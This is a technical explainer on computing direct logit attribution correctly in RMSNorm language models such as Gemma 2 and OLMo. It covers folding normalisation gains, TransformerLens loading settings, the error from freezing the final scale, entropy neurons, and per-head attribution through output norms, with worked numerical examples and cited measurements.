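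For the same reason, centring the weights that read from the stream isn't valid in an RMSNorm model, though it is harmless in GPT-2. In the example, it would turn C's unembedding vector from (1, 1) into (0, 0).

In Gemma 2, centring the output matrices of attention layers and MLPs would not give the stream a mean of zero, because the output norm then multiplies each entry by a different gain, which generally makes the mean nonzero again. Centring would also change the scale of the output norm, and therefore the length of the vector that the layer adds to the stream.

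### Gemma stores the gain as an offset

The Gemma 2 code adds 1 to the stored gain before multiplying, so its RMSNorm computes

(1 + γ) ⊙ x / r

where γ stands for the numbers in the checkpoint. In every folding formula above, γ becomes 1 + γ, and the folded unembedding vector is (1 + γ) ⊙ uₜ.

Ceramic AI, a company that proposes the same kind of storage, justifies it by the effect of weight decay, which is often used in training and pulls parameters towards zero. Pulling an ordinary gain towards zero switches off that entry of the vector, whereas pulling an offset towards zero returns the gain to 1, where it has no effect. The company says this matters in practice because OLMo 2's training configuration appears to apply weight decay to its normalisation layers.

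Forgetting to add the 1 affects some entries more than others. A stored value of 0.2 means a factor of 1.2, so using 0.2 shrinks that entry to a sixth of its proper size. A stored value of −0.1 means a factor of 0.9, so the mistake reverses the entry's sign. With a stored value of 30, the error is only about 3%. Because the error varies between entries, it can change which components seem most important as well as the size of their contributions.

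The opposite mistake is to add 1 twice, which can happen if a conversion script has already added it. Modular's function has a separate setting for the offset, with a default of 0, and the right value depends on whether the weights it receives still need 1 added. Passing a vector of ones through the model's own normalisation layer shows which factors the layer applies. The root mean square of that vector is 1, so the output equals those factors, apart from the effect of ε and rounding.

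### Gemma shares its embedding matrix

Gemma 2, like GPT-2, uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so the analyst must fold the final gain into a separate copy. Folding it into the shared matrix would also change every input embedding and give the first block the wrong vectors. For the smallest Gemma 2 model, with a vocabulary of 256,000 and a width of 2,304, the copy holds about 590 million numbers and takes up about 2.4 GB at 32-bit precision. An analyst who wants to attribute the logits of only a few tokens can instead copy just those tokens' unembedding vectors and fold the gain into them, without changing the model.

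The shared matrix also affects the attributions themselves. When the input token is t, the embedding writes s·uₜ, where s is the constant that multiplies Gemma's embeddings. Its contribution to the logit of the same token is

s × Σᵢ (1 + γᵢ) uₜᵢ² / r

If every factor 1 + γᵢ is positive, this sum is positive for every token. The embedding therefore pushes the model towards repeating the current token, and other components have to counteract this when repetition would be wrong.

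Logit prisms, a method published in 2024, showed this pattern in an early decomposition of an RMSNorm model, the first Gemma 2B. The method treats the model's nonlinear activations as constants so that the logit becomes a sum. The first Gemma 2B is an easier case than Gemma 2 because it normalises only the inputs of its sublayers and has no caps. For the prompt "The capital city of France is", the embedding made a large positive contribution to the candidate cities' logits and the first attention layer made a similarly large negative one. The author suggested that the shared matrix was the cause. But the candidates in the plot were capital cities rather than the input token, so the formula above doesn't fully account for the result.

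Comparing the candidates was more informative. Attention layer 15 contributed more to the logit for "Paris" than to those for the other capitals, mainly through one head that attended to "France". For the prompt "7+2=", one MLP contributed much more to the logit for "9" than to those for the other candidates. None of its neurons predicted "9" decisively, but their combined contributions peaked there. Both examples show that DLA-style sums carry over to an RMSNorm model, but neither tests by intervention whether the model needs the components these sums identify.

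### What TransformerLens does on loading

TransformerLens can prepare the weights automatically, but its defaults date from the GPT-2 era. Its older interface, HookedTransformer, turns on four preparation steps by default when it loads a model. The table combines the algebra above with the loading code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026).

| Option | Effect on an RMSNorm model | Exceptions in the loading code |
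|---|---|---|
| `fold_ln` | Folds the gains of input norms and the final norm, leaving the output unchanged | Skips OLMo 2 and mixture-of-experts models |
| `center_writing_weights` | Would change the output | Skips OLMo 2 |
| `center_unembed` | Shifts all logits equally and keeps the probabilities, if the model has no final cap | Skips models with a final cap, such as Gemma 2 |
| `fold_value_biases` | Moves constant terms from the heads to the layer's output bias, leaving the output unchanged | None |

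The last option relies on each head's attention weights adding up to 1. Any bias on a head's values then reaches the output in full, whatever the head attends to, so the library treats it as a property of the whole layer. Gemma 2 has no value biases, so the step has no effect on it.

When `fold_ln` is on, the loader replaces the input and final RMSNorms with versions that only divide by the scale. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, the folding function works for RMSNorm as long as bias folding and the centring of reading weights are both off. The documentation justifies centring the writing weights by assuming that a LayerNorm precedes every component that reads the residual stream, and it doesn't mention an exception for RMSNorm. It is therefore safest to set `center_writing_weights=False` explicitly for any RMSNorm model.

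The loader turns off folding entirely for OLMo 2, which has no input norms to fold but does have a final norm before the unembedding. The analyst therefore has to multiply the final norm's gain into the unembedding vectors by hand. The loader also skips folding for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many alternative MLPs. It could in principle fold the gain in these models, but would have to do so in every expert and in the router that chooses between them.

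Version 3 of TransformerLens deprecated the HookedTransformer interface and introduced a second one, TransformerBridge. HookedTransformer rebuilds each model inside TransformerLens, and the guide to TransformerLens 3 describes any difference from the Hugging Face version as a possible source of bugs. TransformerBridge runs the Hugging Face implementation, adds recording points to it and leaves the weights unchanged. If someone moves a script that relied on automatic folding to the bridge and changes only the loading line, the script will therefore use an unembedding without the final gain.

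Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` on the bridge turns on the same four steps. For an RMSNorm model, the call should again include `center_writing_weights=False`. The bridge's code in TransformerLens handles two of the problems described above by copying a shared embedding matrix before changing it and leaving the unembedding uncentred when the model has a final cap. The bridge and HookedTransformer use the same processing function, which does the arithmetic at 32-bit precision, but HookedTransformer still warns against processing a model loaded at lower precision. The call changes the weights in place, so undoing it requires reloading the model.

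TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends compatibility mode for DLA on the grounds that raw weights give wrong attributions. The attributions are wrong if the analyst takes the dot product with the raw unembedding vector. Multiplying that vector by the final gain first gives the same contributions as folding, and on Gemma 2 this is often simpler because it leaves the model unchanged.

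The same page warns that logits will no longer match Hugging Face's after processing. On GPT-2, this is because centring the unembedding shifts every logit. Folding alone doesn't shift them, so on Gemma 2, with both kinds of centring off, the logits before and after processing should agree apart from rounding. According to a comment in the bridge's code, two standard ways of computing attention differ by about 0.001 at 32-bit precision. A much larger discrepancy in the logits probably means that a gain is wrong or something has centred the weights.

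## What freezing the final normalisation scale leaves out

Direct logit attribution (DLA) divides each component's write to the residual stream by the final normalisation scale recorded during the run. That scale depends on the length of the residual vector, which every component that writes to the stream affects. DLA doesn't count this part of a component's influence.

Whether the omission matters depends on the question. DLA shows exactly how the logit that the model produced divides among the components. To find what the logit would have been without a particular head, an analyst can instead compute the head's direct effect by subtracting the head's write from the final residual vector, recomputing the scale and taking the change in the logit. Later components keep their outputs from the original run, so the direct effect, like DLA, leaves out any influence the head had through them.

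### The difference between DLA and the direct effect

Let r be the final residual vector, c the write of one component, s(r) the root mean square of r, and u the token's unembedding vector with the gain folded in. In an RMSNorm model the raw logit is then u · r / s(r), the DLA of c is u · c / s(r), and

direct effect(c) = u · r / s(r) − u · (r − c) / s(r − c)

Splitting u · r into u · c and u · (r − c) brings out the DLA:

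direct effect(c) = DLA(c) + u · (r − c) × (1/s(r) − 1/s(r − c))

The product after the plus sign is the scale term. Its first factor, u · (r − c), is the other components' combined contribution to the token before normalisation. The bracket measures how much c changes the number that divides this contribution. The direct effect is therefore c's own contribution plus the change it causes in the other components' contributions.

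A component that lengthens the residual vector shrinks the contributions of the others. If the others favour the token on balance, the scale term is negative and the direct effect is lower than the DLA. A component that shortens the vector by cancelling part of the stream enlarges the other contributions, so the scale term has the opposite sign. The scale term is zero only if c leaves the length unchanged or the other writes sum to zero along u.

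The same identity has a form that is easier to compute. With k = s(r) / s(r − c),

direct effect(c) = k × DLA(c) + (1 − k) × logit

An analyst who has stored the component writes needs only one more number for each component, the root mean square of r − c, and doesn't have to run the model again. The derivation for LayerNorm is the same, with centred vectors in place of the raw ones and the standard deviation in place of the root mean square. The constant from the LayerNorm bias appears in both logits and cancels, so for LayerNorm "logit" in the last formula means the logit without that constant.

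This form also shows that freezing the scale matters most for small contributions to a large logit, because the scale term grows with the whole logit and can outweigh them. Suppose the logit is 15 and removing a head would shorten the residual vector by 1%. If the head's DLA is 5, its direct effect is 4.9, which is nearly the same. If its DLA is 0.2, its direct effect is only 0.05, a quarter as large.

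### An example with two components

Suppose u = (1, 1) and the residual vector is the sum of two writes, a = (3, 0) and b = (0, 4). The sum is (3, 4), its root mean square is √(25/2) ≈ 3.54, and the logit is 7 / 3.54 ≈ 1.98.

| | a | b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLA | 0.85 | 1.13 | 1.98 |
| Scale term | −0.28 | −0.57 | −0.85 |
| Direct effect | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.13 |

Removing a leaves (0, 4), with a scale of 2.83 and a logit of 1.41. Removing b leaves (3, 0), with a scale of 2.12 and the same logit. The two direct effects are therefore equal, even though b writes more towards the token than a does. RMSNorm rescales whatever remains to a fixed length, so only its direction affects the logit.

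The DLAs add up to the logit, but the direct effects don't. Removing both writes at once would take away the whole 1.98, well over the 1.13 total from removing them separately, because each component partly compensates for the loss of the other. A chart that stacks direct effects as shares of a total is therefore misleading. DLAs, however, are poor predictions of what a removal would do. In this example, they are too high by 50% for a and by 100% for b.

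### Why gradient times input adds up to zero

Many attribution tools use gradient times input. They take the derivative of the output with respect to each input, here each component write, and multiply it by that input. For a linear function this gives the exact contributions, so with a frozen scale it reproduces DLA. If the software differentiates through the scale as well, the result is

gradient × input(c) = DLA(c) − logit × (r · c) / (r · r)

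The fraction is the component's share of the squared length of the residual vector. These shares add up to 1 and the DLAs add up to the logit, so the whole sum is the logit minus the logit, which is zero. The derivatives cancel because making every write 1% larger doesn't change RMSNorm's output, apart from the effect of its tiny constant ε. An analyst whose attributions add up to roughly zero instead of the logit has probably forgotten to freeze the scale.

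In the example, a accounts for 9/25 of the squared length and b for 16/25, which gives +0.14 for a and −0.14 for b. The negative value is correct for small changes, because the residual vector already points more towards b than u does, so adding slightly more of b would lower the logit. But removing b altogether would also lower it, by 0.57. A derivative is a poor guide to the effect of removing a component when the function is this nonlinear over the range of the change.

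The same cancellation affects attribution patching, a method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation with its value from another prompt. *AtP* (2024) works out the error in this estimate when a whole residual vector is replaced. A gradient taken through the normalisation captures only the part of the change perpendicular to the original vector. Freezing the scale gives a better estimate if the new vector has the same length as the old one, and usually also if their cosine similarity is below one half. It mostly gives a worse estimate if the new vector is close to the old one.

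### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

The best measurement of the gap between DLA and the direct effect comes from researchers who removed LayerNorm from GPT-2. Heimersheim did this first, by fine-tuning GPT-2 small, which took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one GPU. The resulting model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, was 3.00 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages similar to GPT-2's training data. A model he fine-tuned in the same way with LayerNorm in place had a loss of 2.97. The difference was larger on The Pile, a more varied collection, where the losses were 2.90 and 2.85. Heimersheim estimated that shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters would raise the loss by about 0.05.

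He concluded that the common practice of freezing the scale "probably does not obscure important model behaviour". But the model needed fine-tuning to keep working after the change, and its ability to adapt is only indirect evidence of how much the original model relied on LayerNorm.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. They handled the scale for an attention layer's queries and keys separately from the scale for its values, and let the model recover between removals. Training still broke down in the larger models, so they added a penalty that pushed the final scales at different token positions towards a common value. The table gives the losses on The Pile, excluding sequences that contain tokens that never occur in OpenWebText.

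| Model | Original | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

The middle column separates the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of removing LayerNorm. By that comparison, removal raises the loss by about 0.06 in the two smaller models and 0.01 to 0.02 in the two larger ones. Longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap. On the unfiltered Pile, the XL model without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original, although the medians were close (1.09 and 1.01). Almost all of the difference came from a handful of sequences on which the model without LayerNorm was confidently wrong.

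The first version of the paper concluded that LayerNorm can't play a substantial role in language modelling. The 2026 ICLR version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, claims only that these models can perform comparably without it. The narrower claim fits the evidence better, because the models may have learned new ways during fine-tuning to do what they once did with LayerNorm.

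### The 49% error

Baroni and colleagues then computed the DLA and the direct effect of every attention head in GPT-2 small on the logit of the correct next token, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They measured error as the average absolute difference between the two, divided by the average absolute direct effect.

| GPT-2 small | Error of DLA | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 30% to 66% |
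| Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | 58% | 39% to 75% |
| Fine-tuned without LayerNorm | 0% | 0% to 0% |

The zero arises because the two formulas are identical without an input-dependent scale. This confirms that the scale causes the whole discrepancy in the other two models. The same measure gives 75% for the two-component example above, so an error of this size can occur even in a simple case.

The 49% is the error of DLA as an estimate of the direct effect. The DLAs in the original model still add up exactly to the logit. Because the 49% is a ratio of two averages, the error for an individual head may be larger or smaller, and the figure doesn't measure how often DLA and the direct effect disagree about a head's sign or rank.

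The 49% error may also depend on the choice of a single logit. All logits share an arbitrary part, which also enters the scale term and can account for some of the error. This part cancels in logit differences, so their error could be quite different from 49%.

An earlier comparison on GPT-2 small was more reassuring. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) first projected component outputs onto the unembedding without normalisation, then repeated the analysis by patching the direct paths to the logits with the final LayerNorm in place. For the MLP 10 neurons it examined, the results differed only in magnitude. This is compatible with a large average error, because DLA can identify the right components and the tokens they promote while getting the sizes wrong. The scale term should also matter least for components chosen for their strong effect on the task.

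Removing LayerNorm did not similarly improve attribution patching. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 prompts of the "Mary and John" kind, replacing the residual stream before each block. Averaged across layers, the estimates were very slightly further from the true results without LayerNorm than with it, but the difference was far smaller than the variation between layers. Baroni and colleagues concluded that other nonlinearities, such as the softmax in attention and the activation functions in MLPs, cause most of the error. DLA avoids these nonlinearities because it starts from the components' actual outputs and follows only the last step to the logits.

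Analysts who want exact direct effects can use the models without LayerNorm, but these are not the models that most people want to understand. They have higher loss, and they no longer give the first token of a text an unusually long residual vector, as GPT-2 does in its middle layers. According to *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour*, TransformerLens users should set the normalisation type to None after loading the weights, because otherwise the function that scales component writes for DLA gives wrong results.

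Other researchers remove the normalisation during the original training. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) trained small transformers on arithmetic without RMSNorm and applied DLA. On modular addition, the MLPs accounted for 88% to 99% of the correct logit. In versions trained with RMSNorm, the qualitative patterns persisted, but the differences between architectures were smaller. *Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) starts training with ordinary RMSNorm or LayerNorm and gradually turns it into a fixed linear map. It investigates whether the norms inside the blocks need to depend on the input. DLA can match the direct effect only if the final norm becomes fixed as well.

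### Evidence from RMSNorm models

Nobody seems to have published an equivalent of the 49% figure for the heads of an RMSNorm model such as Gemma 2. The closest measurement is in *Surrogate Fidelity*, where Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) studied whether explanations of open models carry over to closed ones. They gave models yes-or-no questions about a passage, deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded the change in the log-odds between the two answers. They then split this change using the identity derived above, with r as the final residual vector for the full prompt and r − c as the one for the shortened prompt.

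In the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models whose internals were examined, the scale term was 6.0% to 16.2% as large as the part that a frozen scale captures. It opposed that part in about half of the cases, so it added noise more than it shifted the results in one direction. Above 3 billion parameters, it showed no clear trend with model size.

These figures are much lower than 49%, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show that freezing the scale causes less error in RMSNorm models. Deleting a sentence changes the output of nearly every component, whereas Baroni and colleagues removed one head's write. Chlenski and colleagues also attributed a difference between two answers, and they divided by the frozen-scale part instead of the full effect. An analyst working on Gemma 2 should therefore not assume that either number applies. Computing k for each head from the stored writes takes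 seconds and gives the actual error for the prompt being studied.

Attributions and interventions also disagree for reasons other than the frozen scale. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) compared a frozen-scale attribution with a derivative-based measure of how each component passes on a change in the input. The two had opposite signs for MLP 28 in Qwen2.5 and for attention layer 13 in Llama 3.2. But at least for the paper's main effect, the final scale didn't determine the sign. The effect stayed positive in Qwen2.5 and negative in Llama 3.2 when the researchers recomputed it with that scale frozen.

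Freezing the scales of norms inside the blocks can also leave out part of an intervention's effect. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) set four unusually large entries of the attention layers' inputs to zero in a 340-million-parameter model. Average accuracy on four tasks fell from 28.9% to 4.5% when the norms recomputed their scales, but only to 15.2% when the scales were frozen.

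### Neurons that act through the scale

Freezing the scale is most misleading for components that work mainly by changing that scale. One such group, called entropy neurons or confidence neurons, sits in the last MLP. These neurons have large output weights but barely change any token's logit relative to the others, so DLA makes them look inert.

A small example shows how they can still matter. Token A has the unembedding vector (1, 0, 0) and token B has (0, 1, 0). The rest of the model writes (5, 1, 1), and the neuron writes (0, 0, 6), which is orthogonal to both unembedding vectors.

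| | Scale | Logit of A | Logit of B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the neuron | 3 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| With the neuron | 5 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The neuron's DLA is zero for both tokens, but the neuron lengthens the residual vector, which shrinks every logit by the same factor. If A and B were the only tokens, the probability of A would fall from 79% to 69%, though A would remain the top prediction.

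*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) showed that GPT-2 small works this way. The paper used a singular value decomposition to sort the directions of the residual stream by how strongly they affect the logits through the unembedding. About a dozen of the 768 directions have almost no influence on any logit. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into these, which is why they have so little direct effect on the 50,257 logits despite their large weights.

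To test whether the neurons act through the final scale, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss twice, once with the scale recomputed and once with it held fixed. The two results didn't differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They differed substantially for the six selected entropy neurons, and in some cases the change with a fixed scale was only a small fraction of the change with a recomputed one. Stolfo and colleagues call the fixed-scale result the "direct effect" and the recomputed-scale result the "total effect", whereas Baroni and colleagues use "direct effect" for a result with the scale recomputed.

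Several differences could explain the apparent conflict between the result for the random neurons and the average error of 49% for heads. A single neuron usually writes much less than a head, and replacing its activation with an average changes the stream less than removing the write. Adding a constant to all logits also changes each logit but not the loss.

Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in the RMSNorm models LLaMA2 7B and the first Gemma 2B. In LLaMA2 7B, removing these neurons' variation changed the model's uncertainty but rarely its top prediction. They didn't test Gemma 2, whose output norms limit how much any one MLP can lengthen the residual stream, so the finding may not carry over unchanged.

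Baroni and colleagues identified the same three leading entropy neurons in GPT-2 medium before and after removing LayerNorm. Replacing these neurons' activations with averages raised the loss of the original model but had no effect on the model without LayerNorm. That model was also less well calibrated and more confident, with the average entropy of its predictions (a measure of uncertainty) down from 2.86 to 2.53. Baroni and colleagues acknowledge that the neurons' lost effect may not explain all of these differences. In their post on the work, they add that the neurons matter much less in the largest GPT-2 models, perhaps because the unembedding's unresponsive directions are less distinct there.

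These results are evidence against Heimersheim's suggestion that a frozen scale hides nothing important. An analyst asking why the model prefers Paris to Rome can usually ignore entropy neurons, because they shrink the gap between the two logits without reversing it. But they may explain much of why the model is 60% sure rather than 90%. An analyst can find candidates by listing the components that change the scale most, measured by s(r) − s(r − c), next to those with the largest DLA.

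### Papers that leave out the final normalisation

Several papers from 2026 leave the final normalisation out of their formulas altogether, as Wang and colleagues did when they studied the Name Movers. Omitting the scale doesn't change the ranking of components at one token position, but omitting the learned gain can change both signs and rankings, because the gain multiplies each entry of the vector by a different number.

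*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) looks for heads that retrieve an answer from a long text when the answer isn't a literal copy of anything in it. It scores each head by the dot product of its output with the answer's unembedding vector, counting output drawn from the relevant passage and subtracting a baseline for the rest of the text. It then averages these scores over many answer tokens and prompts without dividing by the final normalisation scale, so a position with a long final residual vector counts for more than one with a short vector.

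The ranking still found heads that matter as a group. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the top 50 heads reduced a measure of overlap with the correct answers from 0.401 to 0.000, while the best competing method reduced it only to 0.292. The evidence for individual heads is weaker. Ranking heads by activation patching instead gave a top 10 that shared only 2 heads with the original in Qwen3-8B and 3 in Gemma-3-12B. Activation patching also picks up indirect effects, so the missing normalisation can't explain all of the disagreement. In Gemma-3-27B, disabling the top 20 or 50 heads did more damage when they were chosen by a simpler score based on attention alone.

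Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, used DLA "ignoring layer normalization" to make models follow a system prompt over a conflicting user instruction. They compared how much each head's contribution to the next token drew from each instruction, and edited the heads that drew more from the user's. Omitting the scale affects this comparison only by changing what their fixed margin between the two contributions means, but omitting the gain could change which heads they select.

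The method raised compliance with the system prompt from below 18% to between 70% and 92%. But the results don't depend much on accurate attributions. On Llama-3.1-8B, editing all heads gave compliance 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points higher than editing the selected ones. Selection mainly reduced the share of outputs that degenerated into repetition, from 0.29% to 0.02%.

Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026), in *CoRect*, rely on the formula more heavily. To make models answer from a supplied document rather than from memorised facts, they find MLPs whose output has a negative dot product with the unembedding vector of the answer that the document supports, and cancel that part of the output. They call the resulting increase in the answer's logit "geometrically guaranteed", but the guarantee holds only for their linear formula, not for the model.

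In a two-dimensional example, the gain is (2, 0.5) and the unembedding vector is (1, 2), which fold into (2, 1). An MLP in the last block writes (−1, −2), and everything else adds up to (3, 3). The MLP's dot product with the unembedding vector is −5, so the method removes its write. This changes the final residual vector from (2, 1) to (3, 3) and its scale from 1.58 to 3, and the true logit falls from 3.16 to 3.00. DLA with the gain included wouldn't have predicted the fall either, since it gives the MLP a contribution of −2.53, while the MLP's direct effect is +0.16.

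Using the folded vector (2, 1) for both the selection and the correction would avoid the problem in the last block. Adding a positive multiple of that vector turns the stream towards it, which can't lower the logit even after the model recomputes the scale. This isn't guaranteed in earlier blocks, because every later sublayer responds to the changed stream.

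## Attributing outputs that are normalised before they join the residual stream

In Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, an output norm rescales each sublayer's output before it joins the residual stream, so a head's direct path to the logits passes through two input-dependent scales instead of one.

The extra norm doesn't complicate attributing a logit to whole attention layers and MLPs. Attributing a logit to single heads or neurons requires a correction, which is exact but easy to forget. In one test on OLMo 3, omitting the correction tripled the total.

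### Recording whole sublayers

Let y be the output of an attention layer or MLP before the output norm, and let s be the root mean square of y, including the usual tiny constant ε. Let g be the gain that the output norm applies, which is 1 plus the stored value in Gemma and the stored value itself in OLMo. The sublayer then adds

w = g ⊙ y / s

to the residual stream. The final residual vector is the embedding plus one such w for every sublayer. An analyst who records w can therefore use the direct logit attribution (DLA) formula for RMSNorm models unchanged, and the contributions add up exactly to the raw logit. The calculation doesn't require g or s, because the recorded vector already includes both.

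In the Hugging Face version of Gemma 2, w is the output of `post_attention_layernorm` for an attention layer and of `post_feedforward_layernorm` for an MLP. MaxText calls the same layers `post_self_attention_norm_local` and `post_ffw_norm_local`, and applies each only if a configuration switch is on.

A script written for Llama usually records the output of the attention or MLP module, which on Gemma 2 is y. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) measured the resulting error. For each sentence and block, it added the recorded attention and MLP outputs and compared the sum with the change in the residual stream across the block. On Gemma 2, the median relative error was 0.94 with the modules' own outputs and 8.0 × 10⁻⁸ with the outputs of the two norms. The lower figure is about what 32-bit rounding would produce.

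An error of 0.94 means that the discrepancy was nearly as large as the change the recorded vectors should have matched. It doesn't show whether those vectors were too long or too short, because a vector that points in the right direction gives the same error at 6% of the right length as at 194%.

Vicidomini used the median because some blocks barely change the stream, and dividing by a change close to zero makes the relative error very large even when the recording is correct. The test also needs 32-bit precision because it subtracts two large residual vectors to get a small difference, and rounding errors in a 16-bit format can be as large as that difference.

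A script that handles several models needs to detect output norms. Vicidomini identifies Gemma 2's arrangement by checking for norms both before and after the MLP, and ignores the ambiguous name `post_attention_layernorm`. As a general test for output norms, this rule would miss OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, which have no norm before the MLP. Checking only for `post_feedforward_layernorm` finds both designs.

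### Dividing a write among heads and neurons

The raw output of an attention layer is the sum of its heads' raw outputs. The output norm divides that sum by a single number s and multiplies each entry by a fixed gain. Once the analyst has s, both operations are linear, so they can be applied to each head separately. If h is the raw output of one head, its component write is

c = g ⊙ h / s

with s computed from the complete sum y, not from h. The writes of all the heads then add up exactly to w.

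For example, suppose a layer has two heads, with raw outputs (3, 0) and (0, 4), and every gain is 1. Their sum is (3, 4), which has a root mean square of 3.54, so the layer writes (0.85, 1.13) to the residual stream. The table compares three ways of dividing this vector between the heads.

| Method | Head 1 | Head 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the output norm | (3, 0) | (0, 4) | (3, 4) |
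| Normalise each head by its own scale | (1.41, 0) | (0, 1.41) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| Use the scale of the complete sum | (0.85, 0) | (0, 1.13) | (0.85, 1.13) |

The heads' contributions add up to the right total only if every head's output is normalised by the shared scale. Normalising each head by its own scale also discards the differences in length between their outputs, which makes the heads look equally important.

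To find a head's contribution to a logit, the analyst divides by the final scale as well. Let u be the token's unembedding vector with the final gain folded in, and r the final normalisation scale. Then

DLA(h) = h · (g ⊙ u) / (s × r)

The same formula works for an MLP neuron, where h is the neuron's activation times its row of the output matrix and s is the scale of the complete MLP output. Each neuron in Gemma 2 writes along one fixed line, as in GPT-2, but how far it writes also depends on the other neurons in its layer, because they all affect s.

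The table lists what to record in the Hugging Face version of Gemma 2.

| Part | Vector to record or compute | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | The vector that enters the first block | None |
| Attention layer | Output of `post_attention_layernorm` | None |
| MLP | Output of `post_feedforward_layernorm` | None |
| Head | The head's result times its block of the output matrix | Multiply by g, divide by s of the complete attention output |
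| Neuron | The neuron's activation times its row of the output matrix | Multiply by g, divide by s of the complete MLP output |

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested attribution without this correction on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The analysis projected the outputs of the embedding, heads and MLPs onto a refusal direction and added the results. This direction is the average difference in the residual stream between requests the model refuses and requests it answers. The reconstruction ratio, the sum of the contributions divided by the quantity they should add up to, was 3.05 instead of 1. The raw outputs were longer than the vectors the norms produced from them.

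The analysis had originally checked only that the ratio was at least 0.90, which detected missing components but not overshoot. Reblitz-Richardson changed the accepted range to 0.90–1.10 and brought the ratio to 0.9999 by applying the shared scale and gain to every part.

The correction also changed the relative importance of the components, raising the share of the write credited to MLPs from 0.23 to 0.384. Leaving out the output norm inflates each sublayer's contribution by a different factor, since each has its own scale and gain, but doesn't change the embedding's contribution. Dividing all the contributions by 3.05 would therefore have corrected the total but not the shares.

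For Gemma 3, the best evidence comes from *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026), which trains models to need fewer connections between components for a given behaviour. Before removing any connections, Senthil Kumar checked that the separate heads reproduced the original model. On Gemma 3, this meant computing one scale for each token position from the complete attention output and applying it to every head. The summed head outputs matched the layers' outputs to within a relative error of 6 × 10⁻⁷, and the final logits matched to within 6 × 10⁻⁴. These limits cover all the models checked, including GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, so the error on Gemma 3 alone may be smaller.

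All three measurements come from single-author preprints. That matters little for the correction, because it follows from algebra and anyone can test it on their own model. The sizes of the uncorrected errors are less certain, because each comes from one set of prompts, and the figure for OLMo 3 also depends on the chosen direction.

### Tracing a head's output to earlier tokens

An analyst can divide the write further, by the token positions that the heads read from. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, derived this decomposition for Gemma 2 in order to compare attention patterns between models. With the observed attention weights held fixed, the part of the write at position i that comes from position j is

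cᵢⱼ = g₂ ⊙ Σₕ Aʰᵢⱼ ((g₁ ⊙ xⱼ) Wʰ_V Wʰ_O) / (rⱼ × sᵢ)

Here xⱼ is the residual stream at position j before the block, Aʰᵢⱼ is the weight that head h gives to position j, and Wʰ_V and Wʰ_O are the head's value and output matrices. The attention layer's input norm has gain g₁ and scale rⱼ, and its output norm has gain g₂ and scale sᵢ. In Llama, the formula has no g₂ or sᵢ.

Liang and colleagues write both gains as factors in front of the sum. In code, each gain has to multiply the vector entry by entry, with g₁ applied before the value matrix and g₂ after the output matrix. Moving g₁ to the front would change the result unless all its entries were equal.

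The input scale rⱼ belongs to the position that the head reads from, so it differs between source tokens. They all share the output scale sᵢ, which belongs to the position that receives the write. One token's contribution therefore depends on what the heads read from all the others. If another token adds a long vector to the attention output, sᵢ rises and the first token's contribution shrinks, even though its attention weights stay the same.

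The smallest Gemma 2 model has eight heads in each attention layer but only four sets of keys and values, so pairs of heads share a value matrix. Each head still has its own attention weights and its own block of the output matrix, and the decomposition treats all eight separately.

### Why the output gain can't be folded

An output norm feeds an addition instead of a matrix multiplication, and neither neighbouring set of matrices can absorb its gain.

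Folding the norm's gain backwards into the sublayer's output matrix fails because the norm computes its scale before it applies the gain. Suppose the raw output is (3, 4) and the gain is (2, 1). The sublayer then adds (1.70, 1.13) to the residual stream. With the gain moved into the output matrix, the raw output becomes (6, 4), which has a root mean square of 5.10, so the norm produces (1.18, 0.78). This vector has the right direction but is too short. If every entry of the gain were 2, the norm would cancel the folded gain completely.

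Folding the gain forwards into the matrices that read the residual stream fails because those matrices would also apply it to the embedding and to the writes of every other sublayer. The norms in front of those matrices would also compute their scales from a stream in which this sublayer's write had the wrong size.

The analyst can still combine the gains without changing the model's weights. The vector g ⊙ u in the DLA formula does this for one layer and one token. Each attention layer and MLP needs its own vector because each has its own output gain.

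The output norm divides by s, so the weights alone don't determine how much a head adds to the residual stream. Doubling an attention layer's output matrix doubles both y and s, which leaves what the layer adds unchanged. Comparing the sizes of output matrices between layers is therefore uninformative in Gemma 2. The relative sizes of the heads' blocks within one layer still matter, because they determine how much each head contributes to the layer's total.

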